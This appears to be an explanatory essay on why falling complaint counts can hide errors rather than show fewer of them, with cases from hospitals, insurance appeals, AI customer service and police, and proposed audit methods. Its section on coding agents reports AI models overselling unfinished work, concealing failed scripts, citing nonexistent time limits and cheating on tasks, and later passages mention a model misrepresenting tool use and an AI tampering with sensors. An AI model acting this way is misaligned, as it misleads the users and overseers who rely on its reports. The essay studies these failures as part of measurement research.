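If 0.4 percent of injured patients complain, a hospital with 1,000 injuries a year would expect only four complaints, and chance alone would often produce two or six. If injured patients became slightly more willing to complain, so that 8 in 1,000 did so instead of 4, the hospital would seem twice as dangerous even though the number of injuries had not changed.

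The difficulty of claiming does not seem to be the main reason so few injured patients claim. Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, used the same hospital records to see how many injured patients claimed compensation. Patients in New Zealand do not have to prove negligence to get compensation, and few use a lawyer. Even so, only 6 of the 210 injuries that qualified, or 2.9 percent, led to a claim. The figure rises to 4.8 percent under the national insurer's more generous view of which injuries qualified.

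Bismark and colleagues regard 2.9 percent as a lower bound, because their data left out most falls and fractures and because patients filed unusually few claims for 1998. The figure is still close to earlier estimates from New York, Utah and Colorado, where patients have to sue. In Copenhagen, which also has a no-fault system, another review found claims for 2 of 209 injuries that might have qualified for compensation.

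If lawyers and legal costs stopped most people from claiming, New Zealand should have had far more claims than New York. Bismark and colleagues suggest that many patients do not know their care injured them, because a medical injury is hard to tell from the progress of a disease. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that most injuries drop out at the naming stage. The comparison does not prove this, however, because New Zealand patients may also have less reason to seek money, since their hospital care is free and the median award was only about NZ$4,300.

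Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, took 498 adverse events from the records of 14 Dutch hospitals and searched for them in informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports. Only 18 of the events, or 3.6 percent, appeared in any of the four, and staff had reported only 10. The researchers deliberately included many patients who had died, so the sample contained serious cases.

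In one year, patients and relatives at these hospitals made almost 3,400 informal complaints, and staff filed about 5,600 incident reports. Most did not concern adverse events. Even among patients who had an adverse event, only 23 of 83 reports were related to it. A family might complain about how a doctor spoke to a patient but not mention that the patient received the wrong dose. A hospital that taught its doctors better manners would probably get fewer complaints, and patients would be right to welcome the change, but the training would not prevent dosing errors.

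### What successful appeals say about the other denials

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a step called prior authorization. It is especially common in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people eligible for Medicare, the public program mainly for older Americans. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

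It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials are wrong. But people choose which denials to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, s the share of those that were wrong, and x the share of the remaining denials that were wrong. Then

share of all denials that were wrong = a × s + (1 − a) × x

If every overturned denial was wrong, the first term is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9 percent. The appeal figures don't measure x, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, so the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 9 percent (if x is zero) to 98 percent (if x is 100 percent). An insurer and its critics could cite the same appeal data for error rates almost 90 percentage points apart.

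An audit can narrow this range. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Medical coding experts reviewed all of them, and doctors examined the medical records in some. The office estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80 percent of the denials that people appealed. Applying that rate to all denials would have overestimated the errors about sixfold.

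But the audit suggests that appeals are a weak remedy. Within three months, insurers had reversed wrong denials amounting to only 3 percent of all denials, mostly after an appeal. Another 10 percent were wrong and still in force, so people who relied on appeals to find the errors would have missed roughly three quarters of them. Even a successful appeal could come late. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for approval of a CT scan, although the doctor's first request already contained enough evidence.

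The 13 percent figure depends on what counts as an error. Many of the denials counted as wrong were based on insurers' own clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan. Federal guidance at the time was too vague to settle whether insurers could use such criteria. The sample also covers only one week, and much may have changed since 2019.

A high success rate on appeal can have causes other than bad denials. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor then supplied on appeal, as KFF points out. An insurer may also reverse a denial to protect its plan's star rating, a public score of quality. If the insurer rejects an appeal, an independent reviewer hears the case, and a loss there counts against the rating. In an analysis of care after hospital stays, KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse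 a denial rather than take that risk.

An insurer that conceded every appeal would lose 100 percent of them, however accurate its denials were. It would resemble Prendergast's officials, except that it would yield only to people who persist, as the company with tiers of customer service does.

Appeals succeed much more often for some kinds of care than for others. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concerns admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where many patients recover after leaving hospital. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for doctors in long-term care, people appealed 18 percent of denials of these admissions in June 2024, and insurers overturned 95 percent of those appealed. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports that insurers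 overturned 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals.

Insurers may make more mistakes about nursing facilities. Or they may defend their refusals harder when more money is at stake. An average stay in inpatient rehabilitation cost traditional Medicare about $20,000 in 2018, compared with less than $12,000 in a skilled nursing facility. A larger share of appeals against rehabilitation denials may also be weak. Only a review of the cases could distinguish between these explanations.

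People appeal even less often when the dispute is over a bill for care they have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that Americans buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov. Insurers offering these plans denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed about 263,000 of the denials, or 0.3 percent, and insurers upheld about two thirds of those.

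Many of these denials probably gave patients nothing to complain about. A quarter of the reasons insurers recorded were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and a doctor's office can often send a corrected claim without involving the patient. But some patients do not appeal because they do not know they can. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 34 percent of people with these plans knew they had the right to take a denial to an outside reviewer.

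The Medicare Advantage figures also show how much a rate depends on the number of decisions it is divided by. UnitedHealth and Elevance, another large insurer, each denied about 13 requests per 100 members. But UnitedHealth's denial rate was 12.8 percent and Elevance's was 4.2 percent, because UnitedHealth received only 1 request per member and Elevance received 3. An insurer could halve its denial rate by requiring approval for twice as many services and always granting it for the new ones. Its appeals and errors per decision would also halve, but just as many patients would go without care they were entitled to. The difference between the two companies may have innocent causes, such as which services their members need.

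### When silence counts as success

Some companies that sell AI customer service treat a customer's silence as evidence that the AI system solved the problem. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution". Its help page says that assumed resolutions include conversations where the customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves.

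Intercom has a sensible reason for the rule. Satisfied customers often close a chat window without saying thank you, so counting only confirmed resolutions would miss a lot of good answers. Charging for resolutions also gives Intercom more reason to improve Fin than charging for every message would.

Intercom has added several safeguards. It does not charge when a customer asks for a person, or when Fin, under its default settings, detects frustration and hands the conversation over. A greeting from Fin or a question that the customer ignores does not count as an answer. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if it has already billed for that period.

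Another of Intercom's rules has the opposite effect. A business can have Fin collect information from customers who ask for more help or for a person. If the customer stops replying before providing it, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Because of this extra step, a conversation in which the customer said the answer was not enough can count as a success.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 customers contact a business. Fin solves the problems of 500, another 200 give up quietly, and 300 ask for a person. The first two groups count as resolutions, for a total of 700. If the business asks the other 300 for more information and 100 of them give up, the total rises to 800. The business pays $99 more and its resolution rate rises from 70 to 80 percent, but Fin has solved the same 500 problems.

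Outsiders do not know how many assumed resolutions are real. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest (2025) counted one business's tickets from four weeks. Fin took part in 40 of them, and Intercom marked 16 of those as resolved, a rate of 40 percent. In bosbeest's judgment, Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which would make the true rate 17.5 percent.

This report comes from only one unhappy customer, and part of the dispute was about tickets that an employee had answered after Fin. Intercom had told customers at an event that it would not count those tickets, but later said this was a mistake and that such a ticket counts unless the customer asks for more help. By then bosbeest cared less about the bill than about the statistics, which were too unreliable to use.

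Another Intercom customer had a much better experience. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a later thread started by evidueMaker (2026), this customer described a few audits at a business with about 2,000 conversations a month. The audits typically found only a handful of conversations that Intercom had counted as resolved while the person seeking help was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the person did not follow or did not like.

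Both reports could be accurate, since businesses get different kinds of questions. The reports also used different standards, because the first measured whether Fin had solved the problem, while the second counted a correct answer as a success even if the customer failed to use it. A correct answer is not an error, but a business that wants to know whether its customers got help also needs to count the correct answers that customers failed to use.

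The thread began with a question about people who give up on Fin and then email or phone. Intercom deducts a resolution only when the customer returns to the same conversation, so it would still count these cases as resolved. Nobody who replied had measured how often this happens. Some participants, including evidueMaker, who said so openly, were developing products to detect such failures, so they had a reason to think the problem was large.

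Nothing here shows that Intercom designed its definition to hide failures. It can easily see its own chat window but usually cannot see a business's telephone records. Still, Intercom earns money when a customer stays silent and nothing when the customer asks for a person. If developers trained an agent on this count, they would reward it for getting people to leave quietly by any method, including the false claims of success that Advani found.

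### Complaints that the police leave out

In the mid-2010s, the New York Police Department began holding neighborhood meetings where residents could informally tell officers their concerns. The sociologist Tony Cheng studied how the police handled what they heard. According to *policing community complaints*, a summary of his research in Contexts, they filtered complaints at three stages. They first chose where to hold the meetings and whom to invite, then which complaints to enter in the official record, and finally which to report online.

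Cheng found that the police never properly documented 88 percent of the complaints that asked for reform of excessive or unequal policing. They publicized only complaints that asked for more police services or that they could interpret that way. A resident who read only the published accounts would think the neighborhood wanted more policing and had few objections to how officers behaved.

Choosing whom to invite is a form of steering. Leaving a complaint out of the record lowers the filing rate at the last step, after a person has noticed a problem, blamed the police for it and told an officer so in person. That person may well believe the complaint is on file. Leaving it out is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

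A neighborhood officer can easily write down a complaint about a broken streetlight or a noisy bar and pass it on, but can do little about a complaint that the whole department stops too many young men. Some officers may have left out complaints of the second kind simply because no form had a place for them, rather than by calculation. The effect on the record is the same, but if the form is the cause, a better form would help more than a new supervisor. Cheng's evidence also comes only from one department's informal meetings, and formal complaints in New York go to a separate civilian agency.

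That agency's records suggest another kind of friction, the risk of reprisal. *Complaints about police misconduct have adverse effects for Black civilians* (Kraft and Newman, 2023) compared monthly complaints to New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board with monthly police stops between 2003 and 2014. The stops were part of stop and frisk, a program that a federal judge ruled unconstitutional in 2013. Kraft and Newman predicted each month's stops from earlier stops and complaints to see whether stops or complaints tended to change first.

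Police stops of Black civilians tended to increase after complaints by Black civilians increased, while stops tended to fall after complaints by White civilians increased. Officers learn who made a complaint, and they usually hear about it within two to four weeks, when the board arranges to interview them, so a month is a reasonable interval for such a response.

The increase in stops followed only complaints against White officers, and it depended on the officers knowing about the complaint. It was also limited to stops that left more to an officer's discretion, and to precincts with large Black populations. An ordinary crackdown that sent more officers into Black neighborhoods might raise complaints first and keep stops rising for months, but it would be unlikely to produce this combination.

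Because the data do not identify individual officers or complainants, Kraft and Newman cannot show that the officers who faced complaints made the extra stops, or that those officers stopped the people who had complained. An increase in stops gives people a reason to be afraid to complain, and no review of the complaint form would reveal that reason, but the increase does not prove that people became afraid.

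These results only partly match those from Los Angeles, where officers responded to stricter handling of complaints by making fewer arrests. New York officers seem to have made fewer stops after complaints from White civilians and more after complaints from Black civilians. The two responses partly cancel out in the city's total number of stops. An open complaint may also have harmed an officer's career less in New York than in Los Angeles.

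### Coding agents that oversell their work

Cases from everyday use become known only when somebody discovers that something went wrong. When a system's errors are well hidden, people find few cases, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs. Known cases are also weak evidence about causes, because there is rarely a second system that is identical except for how its owners judge it. They are useful mainly for showing in detail how a failure stayed hidden.

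*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a detailed account of how AI models misreport their work. Greenblatt had mostly been using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, as agents for programming and research. He found that they often oversold their work, played down or left out problems, and claimed to have finished when they plainly had not.

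In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it did none of the testing in its plan. The existing tests still passed because the code they checked had not changed. In its summary, the model said it had kept the old versions for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

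Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. He asked about it, and it turned out that the model had detected that the script failed.

The computer setup meets the earlier test for hiding an error because the model had a record of the failure and did not mention it. The user had no reason to object until he tried to use the result. Users posted alarming GPT-4o conversations in 2025, but they have little reason to post a transcript in which an agent reports a finished job, because it looks like good service.

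Greenblatt tried to solve the problem by having other AI systems review the work. This helped, but the reviewers sometimes accepted the first agent's flattering account of its work, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He also set up a check that would not let an agent stop until it had stated that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes made this statement falsely. They also excused unfinished work by citing nonexistent time limits.

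Asking directly often worked better. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not. Another model combined several solutions to a problem without disclosing that one of them had cheated to get its good score, but it disclosed this as soon as he asked. Asking takes almost no effort, but a user who believes the model's summary has no reason to do it.

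The main alternative explanation is that the models lacked ability. Greenblatt accepts that he often could not tell whether a model was hiding a flaw or had missed it. The best evidence that a model already had the information comes from cases where it named the problem as soon as he asked. Even these cases are not conclusive, because a pointed question may lead a model to check something it had overlooked.

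Greenblatt suspects that the cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model can earn reward for work that only looks complete. Wen and colleagues produced a similar effect in their experiment, so the idea is plausible, but Greenblatt could not test it because he did not have access to Anthropic's training. He does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. His report shows how an agent can keep a user from noticing an error, but it includes no figures on complaints or ratings, so it does not show that anyone rewarded the agent for drawing fewer complaints.

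His experience is also unusual because he gives agents very large and difficult tasks, often lets them work for a long time without supervision, and picks problems whose results are hard to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. But he examines the results more carefully than most users would, so a typical user with the same tasks would probably notice fewer of the failures.

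Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, though Greenblatt thinks this was mostly because it had a context window five times as large. But it cheated much more, and on some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. He was giving it harder problems by then, which may explain part of the increase.

When Greenblatt wrote the report, Anthropic had just described a newer model, Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. He had not used it, but guessed from Anthropic's documents that it was somewhat but not hugely better, partly because it still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. Among later models, Opus 4.8 almost never lied to customers in KnownLieBench, but Opus 5 mostly ignored refund requests in the vending simulation. Neither test measures whether an agent reports honestly on a long programming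 job.

Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. The forecast covered tasks about as demanding, relative to the models of the time, as the ones he was setting. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on work that is extremely hard to check, such as conceptual research that experts disagree on. Companies have a commercial reason to fix the failures their customers notice and much less reason to fix the others. If he is right, complaints about coding agents will fall, partly because the agents do better work and partly because the remaining failures are the ones users are least able to see.

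## Measurements that tell fewer errors from fewer complaints

If the retailer's complaints fall from 200 to 100, an audit can show whether its errors fell too. The retailer can compare complaints per audited error, which is the number of complaints divided by the number of errors the audit implies, before and after the drop. In the example of 100,000 decisions, this rate starts at 200 / 5,000, or 4 percent. If the retailer halved its errors, the rate stays at 4 percent (100 / 2,500). If it instead took one of the four routes that reduce complaints without reducing errors, the rate drops to 2 percent (100 / 5,000).

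This calculation should count only well-founded complaints. If it included unfounded ones, the retailer would start with 390 complaints, or 7.8 percent of its errors. Halving its errors would then raise that percentage to 11.8, because about 195 unfounded complaints would remain. So somebody has to check a sample of the complaints as well as a sample of the decisions.

The figure can also drop without the retailer hiding errors or deterring complaints. Suppose the retailer fixes the faults behind half of the 2,000 errors that customers notice, but none of the 3,000 that they don't. Errors fall to 4,000 and complaints to 100, so the figure drops to 2.5 percent.

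An audit also makes complaints more useful until the next one. Dai and colleagues derive a formula for estimating how often harm occurs from how often people report it. Applied to the retailer, it is

error rate = (c − u) / (r − u)

where c is the share of all decisions that draw a complaint, r is the share of wrong decisions that do, and u is the share of correct decisions that do. With c at 0.39 percent, r at 4 percent and u at 0.2 percent, the error rate is 5 percent. But r and u have to come from an audit, and they go out of date. If vouchers later halve r without the retailer realizing it, c falls to 0.29 percent and the formula gives an error rate of 2.4 percent, while the real one is still 5 percent.

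### What an audit costs

Suppose the retailer audits 1,000 random decisions before its complaints fell and another 1,000 afterward. If its error rate dropped from 5 to 2.5 percent, the audits should find about 50 errors and then 25. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such audits varies by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0085

The drop of 0.025 is about three times this, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same 2,000 checks would be enough for a company that made 100 million decisions. Smaller improvements take far more checks to confirm. To detect a fall from 5 to 4.5 percent just as clearly, the retailer would have to audit about 33,000 decisions each time.

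In an audit of labels in an image dataset, the methods in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate an error rate of 8 percent to within two percentage points. A sample of fixed size would need only about 750, but these methods let auditors look at the results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough.

Meta regularly audits the posts that its automated systems and reviewers remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of these posts, which Meta uses to estimate what share broke its rules. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that around 91 percent of removals on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 8 or 9 percent were wrong.

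Appeals would suggest a much higher error rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that social media users in the European Union brought to this independent body from April 2025 to March 2026. When the body could review a removed post, it overturned 55 percent of Facebook's removals and 47 percent of Instagram's. As with insurance denials, people probably appeal the decisions they think are wrong. The two sources also differ because Meta's figures are worldwide and Meta grades its own decisions.

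The share of complaints that succeed varies widely with who files them and what they are about. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated from the platforms' reports that YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of the decisions users complained about in the second half of 2025, while the clothing marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent. These rates alone don't show that YouTube is ten times as accurate, because the two platforms may receive different kinds of complaints.

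Meta's audit of removals does not measure how often Meta leaves up posts it should have removed. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platforms' decisions in 63 percent of the disputes it reviewed about posts they had left up. A platform that removed only the most obvious violations would get an excellent score for its removals and ignore the rest, like the Los Angeles officers who drove past crimes. Meta therefore also estimates how common violating content is on its platforms.

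### Following an error until somebody complains

Once the retailer knows that complaints per audited error have dropped, it can find the step responsible by contacting the customers whose cases the audit found to be wrong. It should first ask a neutral question, such as whether anything went wrong with the refund, because a pointed question would reveal the error. It can then ask whom they blamed and what they did about it. The table shows what the retailer would learn from 1,000 errors, and how many decisions it would need to audit in each period to see the change as clearly as in the earlier calculation.

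| | Errors noticed | Grievances | Complaints | Decisions to audit in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 200 | 40 | |
| After hiding errors | 200 | 100 | 20 | 1,800 |
| After placating or persuading | 400 | 100 | 20 | 3,150 |
| After adding friction | 400 | 200 | 20 | 22,500 |

The numbers in the last column assume that every customer answers. They grow because few errors reach the later steps. Most organizations cannot audit 22,500 decisions, so a cheaper measurement for each route is useful.

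### Planting errors to see who notices

A researcher who plants errors doesn't need an audit to find them. Planting about 90 before a change and 90 after it would be enough to detect a fall from 40 to 20 percent in the share that people notice. Planting errors in real customers' refunds would be wrong, so the people looking for them should be volunteers or paid testers.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used planted errors to test AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. Three medical students played patient, doctor and interpreter in five scripted appointments containing 20 interpreting mistakes, and the researchers counted how many ended up in the notes. To measure how many mistakes doctors notice, the researchers could also give doctors the notes and count how many they catch.

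Planted errors also need checking, because some turn out not to be errors. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model spoil good answers, for instance by deleting a crucial detail or reversing cause and effect. People who reviewed a sample found that 92 percent of the spoiled answers to technical questions were wrong, compared with 59 percent of the spoiled creative writing.

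Surveys are another way to learn about errors that never became complaints. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of these users, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation, and about half considered the errors insignificant or minor. A company that counted only doctors' complaints would probably hear about very few of these errors. But the doctors could report only what they had noticed, and the review *For the record* warns that omissions from AI scribes' notes may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to realize that something is missing.

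### Where complaints stop

An organization can detect friction in its complaint process from its own logs. The retailer can count how many people open its complaint form, how many submit it and how many submissions it records as complaints. If 400 people still open the form each year but submissions fall from 200 to 100, the form is the likely cause of the drop.

Appeals Centre Europe's figures on suspended accounts show how useful such counts can be. By March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests to review a suspension. More than 5,000 were within its remit, but it had reviewed the evidence and reached a decision in fewer than 150. Most of the eligible cases stalled because the platform did not provide the post that had led to the suspension, so a better request form would have done little for these users.

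Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favor by default when a platform sends it nothing, and such decisions made up 72 percent of its total. Users won 88 percent of all its cases but only 59 percent of those it reviewed. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5 percent of cases at all such outside bodies in late 2025, and default decisions may explain much of that figure too.

Logs don't record customers who never look for the complaint form, so the retailer should also track complaints to outside bodies such as regulators and banks. Customers who missed an error or accepted an excuse have no reason to complain to these bodies. If internal complaints halve while outside complaints stay level or rise, the most likely explanation is friction in the retailer's complaint process.

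However, complaints to outside bodies face their own obstacles. Platforms let their decision stand in about 27.6 million of the internal complaints that Maynard counted, yet people took only 14,989 disputes to an outside body in the same six months, about one for every 1,800. The numbers can also grow for reasons unrelated to errors. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but between those months it had begun to accept cases about Instagram and suspended accounts.

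Penalties for complaining are easy to overlook. In those six months, YouTube decided 7 million complaints and issued about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Many of the suspensions may have been justified, but anyone comparing the number of complaints to YouTube from year to year needs to know whether it has become more willing to suspend people.

### Checking cases that customers dropped

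To detect placating, the retailer can have staff use the records to re-decide a random sample of cases in which a customer objected and then let the matter go. Suppose staff would reverse 20 percent of the cases from before a new script was introduced and 40 percent of those from afterward. Then the script is probably causing customers to drop good claims. The federal audit of Medicare Advantage denials was similar, since most of the patients in its sample had not appealed.

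Reversals show that a customer had a good case but not why the customer dropped it. The retailer can find out by asking what the customer believes, such as whether the store's policy covered the purchase. The answer shows whether the customer knowingly took a voucher to save time or believed an invented rule. A satisfaction survey cannot show this, and a misled customer may well give a higher rating than one who knew the policy.

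Experiments on AI systems already compare the errors people notice with the errors that occurred. KnownLieBench recorded whether simulated customers caught an agent's lies, and Wen and colleagues checked evaluators' verdicts against the correct answers. A company could do the same with real customers, provided it paid the refunds it found it owed.

### Comparing groups of users

To detect steering, the retailer has to calculate error and complaint rates separately for each group of customers. Suppose the group that files more complaints shrinks from half of the retailer's decisions to a fifth, and nothing else changes. Complaints fall from 200 to 140, and complaints per audited error fall from 4 to 2.8 percent. Within each group, though, complaints per audited error stay the same, at 6 percent and 2 percent. If the retailer applies each group's current complaint rate to the old mix of customers,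 it gets 200 complaints, so the change in customers accounts for the whole drop.

This adjustment does not show whether errors have moved from one group to another. Checking that requires a separate audit of each group. Small groups need their own samples, because 1,000 random decisions would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2 percent of customers and, at the usual rate, only one error among them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained singled out a group of that size.

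A few users can also distort a complaint count. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) analyzed 283 negative ratings of comments by an AI system that reviews research papers, and found that 41 of them concerned one paper because one user downvoted heavily. Excluding that paper did not change the ranking of likely problems, but it reduced the number of negative ratings by about a seventh.

AI developers can hold the mix of users fixed, which human institutions cannot do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write another. OpenAI then searches the new answers for undesirable behavior, without waiting for anyone to complain. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

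The method would have caught a failure called "calculator hacking" before release, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. Few users could have noticed. GPT-5.2 also rarely classed simulated conversations as tests. It did so for 5.1 percent of them, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost 100 percent of conventional tests.

The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and sometimes by about 10, which is a lot for judging whether errors have halved. OpenAI can check them against real conversations after release. The method is also unlikely to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and old conversations cannot show whether a new model causes some users to leave.

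For some kinds of problem, researchers can measure how readily people report without any audit. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports about street trees in New York. A neighborhood with few reports might have few fallen trees or residents who seldom report them, and the number of reports alone cannot distinguish the two. Repeat reports can, because the first one proves that a problem exists and later ones show how often people report a problem that does. The reporting rate is then

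later reports / total time observed after the first report

If 50 fallen trees each lie for four days after the first report and together draw 100 more reports, people report each tree at an average rate of 0.5 times a day. The average wait for a first report is then two days. Using this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens.

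The method requires several people to find the same problem and report it independently. It cannot help with a refund, which concerns one customer. It might work for a fault that many chatbot users encounter, as long as they don't report it because of each other's posts.

### When the audit itself is wrong

All these measurements depend on somebody recognizing an error, and training on human approval can make errors harder to recognize. AI reviewers are not a safe substitute for human ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of revised answers to real users. In each pair, only one revision had fixed the problem the user had pointed out. When a large model had written the revisions, the judge preferred the one that fixed the problem 34 percent of the time.

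Planted errors can show how much an audit misses. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60 percent of faults than if it catches 99 percent. Assuming no false alarms, the real fault rate is 5 percent in the first case and just over 3 percent in the second. This correction works only if the planted faults are about as hard for reviewers to spot as natural ones.

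Audit results can also change when the system does not. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity and sexual content on Instagram in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers and organized their work. The retailer can avoid this problem by mixing old and new decisions and giving them to the same reviewers without dates.

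If no reviewer can recognize the errors, a developer would need another way to detect them. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the alignment research organization ARC, considers an AI system that tampers with a sensor so that everything looks fine. The good readings then have a different cause inside the model than normal good readings do, and ARC hopes to use that difference to detect the tampering. This approach is still being researched, so a company cannot yet rely on it to check its complaint figures.

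An audit score also becomes a target once someone rewards it. American states check their own food assistance programs for mistakes, and the federal government paid bonuses to the states with the lowest or most improved error rates. The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2013 several states followed a consultant's advice to bias these checks and received bonuses they had not earned as a result. The consultant paid $751,571 to settle the case.

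Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that eight states claimed error rates of 1.16 percent or less in 2014, when the national rate was 3.66 percent, and that seven of the eight had been the consultant's clients. Good advice would also reduce real errors, so low rates alone would not prove manipulation. Reviewers with no stake in the score could recheck a sample of the same cases to find out whether errors had actually fallen.

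### Keeping complaints out of training

One way to keep complaints useful as a warning is never to train the AI system to reduce them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* makes the same argument about tests for misaligned AI. If you look for a French speaker by asking people to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation, the first person to come along will get it from ChatGPT.

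Suppose the retailer's developers have 100 designs for a refund system, 10 of them accurate. Before any training to reduce complaints, 9 of the accurate designs and 9 of the other 90 draw few complaints, so a design that draws few complaints has a 50 percent chance of being accurate. If the developers then train all 100 designs until they draw few complaints, the number of complaints no longer helps identify the accurate ones, and the chance falls to 10 percent.

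The post acknowledges that withholding complaints helps much less when accurate designs are rare and a low complaint count is weak evidence of accuracy. If 1 percent of designs are accurate, and accurate designs are twice as likely as inaccurate ones to draw few complaints, a design that draws few complaints has only about a 2 percent chance of being accurate.

Withholding complaints from training is also harder than it sounds. Developers who keep adjusting a design until complaints fall are training on complaints by hand. Setting aside one region's complaints as a check would not help much, because a system that learns to hide errors in the other regions will hide them in that region too. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that an ordinary training objective already contains many signals that overlap with the withheld one. A refund system rewarded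 for high satisfaction ratings, or for conversations that end without the customer asking for a person, will learn many of the same habits as one trained on complaints.

When complaints are withheld, developers lose information they may not get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve answers that real users had criticized. A large model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the criticism and 70 percent without it. For a small model, the figures were 53 percent with it and 26 percent without. An AI judge scored these results, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with people's. However, the benefit also appeared with planted errors, where the agreement was strong.

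As a compromise, developers can train the system on errors that complaints reveal but never reward it for a lack of complaints, which it could achieve by keeping customers quiet. When a customer complains, staff check the case against the rules, and if the system was wrong, the developers add the correct decision to its training data. The system will still improve fastest on errors that customers notice and for customers who complain, so the developers should also add errors found in random audits. They then need a fresh sample for the next measurement, because the system may improve only on cases it has already seen.
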